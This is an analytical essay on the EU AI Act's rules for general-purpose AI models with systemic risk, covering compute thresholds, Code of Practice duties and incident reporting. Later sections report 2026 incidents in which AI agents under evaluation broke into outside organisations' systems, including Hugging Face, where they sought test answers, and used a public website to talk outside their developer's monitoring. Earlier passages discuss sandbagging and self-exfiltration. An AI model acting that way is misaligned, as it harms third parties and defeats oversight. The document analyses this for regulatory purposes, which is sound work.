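The case for using compute is mostly practical. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which a provider can estimate before training and a regulator can check against hardware records. Capability tests come later, and their results depend on which tests evaluators choose and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities. Epoch AI also points to a link between training compute and benchmark performance. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present.

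CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine this proxy. For example, if more efficient methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a model equal to one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 5 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold.

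Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of private training text for the 70-billion-parameter one. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the student trains on 15 trillion tokens, its total, including the compute used to generate the text, is about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under 10²⁵. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. When one company makes both models, the Commission could arguably treat the student as a further stage of the teacher's development, so the gap is clearest when a different company does the distilling.

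In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This computation counts towards the total, but it can improve a model's mathematics or programming far more than the same amount used for training on more text, so two models with the same total may differ widely in ability. The formula 6ND also becomes unreliable, because the model may generate many long attempts for each adjustment to its parameters.

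The threshold does not count the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can do much better by reasoning at length before it answers, making a hundred attempts and keeping the best, or working for hours as an agent, and none of this adds to its training compute. This seems the hardest problem to fix by adjusting the threshold, because the customer decides how much compute to use.

A defender of the compute threshold can reply that it is only a first filter. Article 51 bases classification on capabilities, so a provider can argue that a less capable model above the threshold should be excluded, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. A distilled model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced models legally belongs to the class, whatever its compute.

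This reply works better for models above the compute threshold than for those below it. The European Commission interprets the Act as currently requiring providers to notify it only when a model meets a compute threshold. The provider of a small but very capable model would therefore have all the duties of the class without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. The Commission would have to find the model on its own, which is fairly easy if the model tops a public leaderboard but much harder if its developer sells it privately to a few customers.

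### How many models exceed the line, and whether it will move

Counting the models above 10²⁵ FLOP takes some guesswork. Epoch AI reviewed releases by companies known to have enough hardware, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. For lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to be above the threshold, such as the original GPT-4. Because this search picks candidates by their scores, a well-distilled model can look like a much larger one.

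The number of models above the threshold is rising quickly. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A class meant for the most advanced models would then include many that are far behind the frontier.

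The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without amending the whole law, and can add benchmarks and other indicators. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission had not committed to a revision by April 2026 and does not appear to have used the power since.

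Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare the Commission many notifications about middling models. It would also lift the presumption from the 400-billion-parameter model without any change in that model's abilities, and it would still miss small models that distillation has made powerful. Those small models need a capability test that triggers notification regardless of training compute, which the Commission could add in the same delegated act.

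## What developers of the most capable models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53 of the Act. It must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* turns these two duties into three measures. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under the commitments reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that includes detecting and respecting rights holders' reservations of their works from data mining. Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

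Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. Other developers can inspect such a model, so they have less need for separate documentation. The providers must still meet the copyright and training summary duties, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied the same limits. Ending the exemption for the most capable models seems right, because a developer cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

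Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists in its guide to the rules. They must

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
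- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify how thorough the testing must be or how much risk may remain. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which the Act lets providers rely on to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

### The Code and its authors

Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Code of Practice. The drafting took about nine months, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The law firm Freshfields (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

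The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the Code (EPRS, 2025). Thirty-two of them are in the Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) groups these measures under ten commitments for companies that sign the Code.

To see how the commitments apply, suppose a signatory is about to train a model much more capable than any it has sold. The model will write software, work for hours without supervision and answer advanced questions in biology. The company expects training to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model in September.

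### The company's framework

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk in all its models. It must approve the Framework by 29 March, four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires the Framework to contain the company's criteria for judging a risk acceptable and a high-level description of the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates, as long as the company states its assumptions. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the Framework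 must explain how.

Companies can start from a template published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The template is based mainly on the chapter and has sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that it may not fully satisfy the Code.

The Framework must also specify who is responsible for what. The company can satisfy this measure by following a model common in banking, which separates taking risks from checking them. The heads of research and product manage the risks that their own work creates. An executive who runs neither research nor products monitors them. An audit function checks whether the arrangement is adequate and reports to the board or another independent body, and a committee of that body oversees the arrangement. Small companies may use a simpler version. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*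 (October 2026) offers a checklist for this measure, which it found most in need of clarification.

During training, the company runs quick evaluations at trigger points chosen and justified in advance, such as each doubling of the training compute. The company must complete a full assessment before release, and a worrying result may require it to do so earlier. After release, it must review the Framework at least once a year, including any failures to follow it.

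### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The full assessment begins with a list of the systemic risks that the model could pose. The company identifies some of these itself by considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and keeping those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Candidates include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. Every signatory must also include four other risks, even if it thinks its model is harmless.

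Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers accidents as well as attacks. A model can add to this risk by making a weapon feasible for people who lacked the skill, or by increasing the harm that skilled people can do. A company may have to test for these two effects separately, because a trial with novices would show how much the model helps unskilled people but reveal little about how much it could help a trained virologist.

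Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Samwald and colleagues name several possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI models. Their definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately performs below its ability. Such a model would also make the evidence on weapons and hacking unreliable, so a company cannot treat loss of control as separate from those risks.

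The cyber risk concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model's ability to find software flaws automatically counts towards this risk, even though defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws. Ability alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Under the chapter, companies should also consider the balance between offence and defence, including the number and motivation of likely attackers.

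Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at those who make high-stakes decisions. Samwald and colleagues are particularly worried about long exchanges in which people cannot tell that a model is influencing them. This risk is harder to assess than the other three risks because the harm may build up over months and no laboratory test reproduces an election. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, discussed the subject at a meeting in March 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants examined how companies should identify manipulation scenarios.

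Developers must write such scenarios for each risk on the list. For biology, the company in the example might describe a small group with basic laboratory training that uses the model to work out why its experiments keep failing.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The company then has to find out how realistic its scenarios are. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and it evaluates the model itself. Evaluations can include simple sets of questions, red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

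A careless evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model refuses half the questions in a biology test, its score will understate what it knows, and a user who gets round the refusals will draw more knowledge from it than the testers did. Under the chapter, evaluators must have adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be, and they must give it the kind of tools that customers are likely to connect to it. The European Commission cites this last requirement among those that matter for AI agents.

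Evaluators also need time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The results must be sound within the test, hold outside it and be reproducible by others. These standards seem demanding for a young field, especially the requirement that results hold outside the test, given the lack of past cases.

Risk modelling connects the test results to actual harm. The chapter leaves the method to the company. One simple approach is to break a scenario into stages and multiply their probabilities:

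P(attack in a year) = P(attempt) × P(obtains materials) × P(weapon works) × P(release)

Each probability after the first assumes the earlier stages have succeeded. If the company estimates the four figures without the model at 20%, 10%, 1% and 50%, the result is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or one attack in 10,000 years. If the uplift study suggests the model's help would raise the third figure from 1% to 5%, the risk rises to one attack in 2,000 years.

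The evaluation mainly informs the third figure. The other three rest on expert judgement, and a company that put the chance of an attempt at 2% would calculate a tenth of the risk from the same test results. Perhaps for this reason, the chapter does not require numbers. Companies must estimate both probability and severity, but a score such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", is enough.

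### When a company needs outside evaluators

As part of the full assessment, the company must also have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions.

One exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model as well as it would know one of its own. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. But a model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also be the reference, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some models could therefore avoid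 outside testing by comparison with an older model that was never assessed under the Code. The company in the example cannot use this exception, because its model is far more capable than its predecessors.

The other exception is for companies that look for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any. The company must start its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that searched half-heartedly to avoid outsiders would need a good explanation for finding no one. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on the subject in July 2026, partly for their experience in evaluating such models, though some of them may be too busy or know only one kind of risk.

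The workshop concerned who should count as qualified and independent. Under the chapter, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Independence can be hard to judge, since a small firm that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports positive feedback, questions and concerns about the proposal, and describes the AI Office's views as subject to change.

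### Risk tiers and safety margins

The company then uses the evidence to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It does so with risk tiers, which are levels it has defined in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. At least one must be above the model's current level, so that the company has always thought about the next one. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks on every signatory's list. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

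The following tiers for biological weapons are invented, but have the required form.

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain what standard textbooks contain | Refusal of harmful requests |
| 2 | Speed up dangerous work by trained biologists | Filters on requests and answers, strong security |
| 3 | Enable novices to complete steps that defeat them unaided | Vetted users only, stricter security |

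The company also has to make the tiers measurable. It might decide that a model reaches tier 3 when novices using it complete half the tasks in a laboratory planning test. If they complete 38% in the company's trial, the model appears to belong in tier 2.

But the company must include a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues don't specify its size, but it must account for the chance that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that safeguards will fail. The company might add 8 percentage points for better tools that users will connect later, and 6 for abilities that its testers failed to draw out. That brings the figure to 52%, so the company should treat the model as having reached tier 3. An optimistic company that allowed 3 points for each would get 44% and apply the lighter safeguards.

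Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they do not, or foresee that they soon will not, they must act before going further. They can add safeguards, limit who gets the model or hold it back, and must then repeat the assessment. They may also have to withdraw a model already on sale.

### Safeguards and security

The chapter lists safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, none of which is compulsory by itself. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or release it in stages. The safeguards the company chooses must be robust enough for the way it distributes the model. For example, training a model to refuse requests would not be enough on its own if anyone could download and retrain the model.

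Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) describes a well-known recent example of staged release, in which Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners to reduce misuse by cybercriminals and give defenders time to adapt. The article treats this as the kind of measure the Code recommends. Anthropic has signed the Code, but that does not show that the Code caused the decision.

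Security measures protect the model's parameters from theft. Each company must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least outside criminals and insiders. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who already have substantial attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

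That falls well short of what a major state's intelligence service could do. Companies must also plan for "other expected threat actors", which could well include states for a leading developer, though the chapter does not name states. It counts the model itself among possible insiders. The company in the example must isolate its model during training and use so that the model cannot copy its own parameters out. It must also encrypt the parameters, restrict staff access and vet employees. The company may phase in some measures as the model becomes more capable.

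These security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. They also end when the company publishes the model's parameters, however capable the model is. Before publishing them, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, taking into account that it will no longer control any copy.

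### The Model Report

By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Its core is a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins used and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The company has to support this with the following material:

- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
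- its safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or reasons for having none;
- how it intends the model to behave, including the standing instructions it gives the model;
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples let a reader at the AI Office see whether the model was unable to do a task or refused to do it, which a summary score might not show.

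The company can release the model without waiting for a reply to its report. If the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply without delay an interim version that contains its main argument. In the example, customers could have been using the model for three weeks before any official saw the test results.

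Companies have to disclose less to the public than to the AI Office. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires them to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

### After release

Once the model is on sale, the company must look for signs that it misjudged the risk. It can collect complaints from users, pay people who find flaws, search public forums for evidence of misuse or study how customers use the model. In July 2026 the AI Office explained to the taskforce how analysing real use can add to pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Real use matters because customers will connect the model to tools and try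 tasks that no evaluator foresaw.

Unless the model is about as safe as a reference model or safer, the company must also give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any record of the model's reasoning. The company may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it may normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This is a gain for researchers who previously risked losing their accounts when they tested a commercial model.

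The company must keep the Model Report up to date, with an update at least every six months if its most capable model has changed. A deliberate change that undermines the original argument, such as giving the model powerful new tools, requires a new assessment before the change reaches customers. The company must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### What signing does in law

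Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind the providers they cover whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main benefit of signing is simpler supervision. The Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the Code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

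Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter itself that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm UGGC Avocats writes that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but the presumption of conformity applies to harmonised standards, not to the Code. A signatory that followed every measure could therefore still, in principle, breach Article 55. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, although they would remain subject to the Act.

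The Commission said that it would at first treat new signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

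### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The number is a poor measure of how well the Code covers frontier risk, because many of the other signatories are not known for frontier models, and a company without one may choose to sign the safety chapter anyway. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

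Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and the copyright rules were an overreach.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He predicted that the Code would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe, as well as European companies that wanted to build on them.

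The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would still have to comply with the Act and might face closer scrutiny. This answers the suggestion that a company can escape the Act by not signing, but not Kaplan's complaint about scope. That complaint has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention board committees or a healthy risk culture, and CSET judges that the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was already doing. But the Act does require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it is hard to see how a company could do that without testing its models, deciding what risk is acceptable and putting someone in charge.

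Meta refused to sign, but it published its own safety framework in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) included that framework when it compared eight developers' policies with the chapter's measures. If the AI Office asks, Meta has to show that its approach satisfies Article 55.

### The Code since July 2025

In December 2026 the Commission's page still offers the July 2025 version of the text. The AI Office has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027. If the review produces a new version, signatories would have to decide whether to sign it, which gives them some influence over how strict it can become.

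Meanwhile, the AI Office has filled in details through the taskforce, the workshop on evaluators and the study of company responsibilities. These can change how companies apply a measure without requiring them to sign again. But they are weaker than amendments, because a company that disagrees with the AI Office's interpretation can point out that it signed only the text.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

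The main objection to the chapter is that companies write their own acceptance criteria. Suppose two developers build identical models. One sets its limit at the point where a model helps novices make a weapon, and the other at the point where it helps experts invent a new one. The cautious developer must hold its model back, while its rival can release. Both have followed the procedure if each has given a justification for its limit. A company also loses money if it sets its own limit too low.

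Each company also judges only its own models. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, in one year and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%, over ten years. Many people would find that intolerable, even if each company's own figure looked reasonable. The chapter does not require companies to divide up a total risk that society is prepared to accept.

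In the chapter's opening recitals, Samwald and colleagues argue for flexibility because the best ways of making these models safe are still changing. They want companies to advance the methods and to be free to use better ones. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as the field improves, whereas a test fixed in July 2025 might have been useless within a year. They also want measures to be proportionate to the risk.

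The freedom also has limits, because a company must justify its criteria to the AI Office in writing, include a safety margin, and interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. If its criteria are far too lax, the AI Office can conclude that it has not met its duty under Article 55, whether or not it signed.

The drafters' case for letting companies decide is convincing for methods of testing and protection, where the companies know most and the field moves fastest. It is much weaker for the acceptable level of risk, because developers have no special knowledge of how large a chance of mass casualties society will tolerate in exchange for a better model. An official limit would have been difficult to set in 2025 because estimates were so uncertain, but a company setting its own limit faces the same uncertainty.

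Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them go ahead with a riskier model if a competitor has already released a comparably unsafe one. If every developer did this, the least careful one would set the standard for all. At the taskforce's meeting in July 2026, the AI Office said that such clauses were acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that a company must document which competing model it is relying on and which checks it will still carry out. The AI Office has not yet decided how to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous.

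## Reporting serious incidents

When a model with systemic risk is involved in a serious incident, the developer's report on it to the AI Office may be the first sign that the developer's Model Report was wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The EU's rule had its first real test a year later, when AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

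### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), in the European Commission's online copy, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
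- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose and the patient dies, the chatbot's error led to the death indirectly, through the nurse's decision. But a disruption must be irreversible to count, so a power cut that engineers reverse within two days may not qualify, although any deaths it caused would. The Act does not specify how much property damage counts as serious.

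Every entry describes harm that has already happened. A model that tries and fails to break into a water company's network has therefore not caused a serious incident. If it gets in and then leaves, it still may not have caused one, unless it exposed personal data or did other damage while inside.

The definition refers to AI systems, although Article 55 regulates models. This difference probably matters little in practice, since a model can act on other computers only as part of a system.

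### How quickly a company must report

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers to report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does in the ninth commitment of its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The table compares the Code's deadlines for a first report with those in Article 73, a separate rule for high-risk systems.

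| Harm | Code: models with systemic risk | Article 73: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

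Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report must cover the dates, victims, chain of events, evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. It must also state what, if anything, the company recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later.

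Suppose a developer learns on 3 March that its model took part in a serious attack on a hospital's computers. Its first report is due by 8 March. If it files that day and the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 5 April and then at least every four weeks. Even after the hospital's computers are restored, the incident is not resolved until the developer has also assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due 60 days later, by 19 June.

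The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal explains that the Commission expects companies to record information continuously, because traces of an incident may be overwritten or lost before the company knows it happened.

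The companies that signed the Code have committed to these deadlines. Meta did not sign, so it is subject only to the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", though the AI Office could reasonably use the Code's deadlines as a guide to what that phrase means.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. The maker of an electricity grid controller would therefore report to a national authority. The time limit starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident itself. This seems stricter than the Code, under which a company is not late if it has not yet connected the incident with its model.

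The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The same applies to providers of listed high-risk systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

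The reporting duty presumably has little practical effect yet, since the rules for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the duty's first stated aim as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system causing one event. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, with no agreement between the sellers. In such a case, no single provider would see a serious incident of its own to report. The same problem could arise with general-purpose models once agents from several developers interact.

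### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, in May. Its operator, Ruby Central, stopped accepting new registrations for four days from 12 May. It also deleted over 500 malicious files, The Brussels Times reports. It is unclear how many of those files came from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but said it was for "carrying out harmless tasks and gathering public information". The company was still investigating how its agents had behaved during training.

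The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, began on 9 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the AI agents entered Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that the actions had not affected other customers' models, data sets or software packages.

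Hugging Face detected the breach itself and disclosed it on 16 July, stating that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of other organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July. The Brussels Times also mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

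Nobody appears to have been hurt in these incidents, and the known damage was modest: intrusions, a four-day interruption and a good deal of work for the victims. The incidents matter for frontier risk because the agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

### The case for a duty to report Hugging Face

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. At the end of July, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them bilaterally before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Such a briefing is not necessarily a formal report with the contents that the Code requires.

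*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The wording of the Act and the Code gives some support to both conclusions.

OpenAI's duties depend partly on which models took part. Arnold and Llerena describe one of the two models as unreleased, but not GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had a provider's duties for it, whatever the other model's status. An attack by the unreleased model alone would be a harder case, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and MLex (2026) reports doubt about how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test. Under Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, providers should report when the "development or use of the model causes a serious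 incident". However, a recital helps courts to interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles leave out.

It is at least as uncertain whether the intrusion caused a kind of harm that must be reported. It killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI's duty under the Act therefore depended on whether the intrusion seriously harmed property or breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights, such as the duty to keep personal data secure. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether entering a company's servers without destroying anything seriously harms property.

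The Code strengthens the case for reporting. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including cyberattacks, and OpenAI is a signatory. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's list of harms does not include a cybersecurity breach. A company could argue that it must report a breach within five days only if the breach also caused a listed harm. The deadline would then have little effect, so the broader reading seems better, at least for signatories. Since OpenAI reported the incident, no authority had to choose between the two readings.

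### Why OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems

Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public on 11 September, four months after it happened. They alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A week later a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident by then and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said it had been unable to confirm the allegation.

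On OpenAI's account, its agents did nothing harmful and there was no serious incident to report. Even on the researchers' account, it is uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report, because Ruby Central reversed the suspension after four days and an attempt to exploit a flaw is not in itself one of the listed harms. If the agents ran only on models still in training, the exemption for development before release could also apply.

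The harm could have been much larger. Companies routinely install software from registries like RubyGems, so a malicious file that went unnoticed could have spread to many of them.

OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident is the worst of its known cases and the one it reported. The inference is plausible, but two unreported cases are weak evidence for it. A narrow interpretation is easier to defend under the Act's definition than under the Code's five-day rule.

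The larger weakness is that the company makes the first judgement itself, using logs that outsiders cannot see. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report. In early September the Commission warned developers to take reporting seriously. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour, in which its models acted in ways it did not intend, and announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting. The AI Office has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

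### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must include data on near misses in an incident report if the data form part of a pattern that is probably connected to the incident. They do not have to report a near miss on its own. The AI Office might read about it in the next Model Report update, which could be six months away.

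This is a serious gap for catastrophic harm. If a user gets substantial help from a model in planning a biological attack, and the police arrest the user before anyone falls ill, the developer can close the account and file nothing under the ninth commitment. If the police are too late and someone dies, the developer has ten days to report after learning that its model was involved. The German-language website raises the same problem for loss of control. Agents that find a way to communicate outside the channels their developer watches may do no damage, but a regulator would surely want to know about them.

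One argument for a high threshold is that developers deliberately provoke their models in tests, so a duty to report every failure would overwhelm the AI Office. A narrower rule could require companies to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outsider's live systems, with or without visible damage. Anthropic's search found three such cases in over 140,000 runs, few enough for any regulator to handle. The rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident and all three Anthropic cases. It might still have missed the website incident if the agents only posted messages where anyone could post.

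### Who learns of an incident

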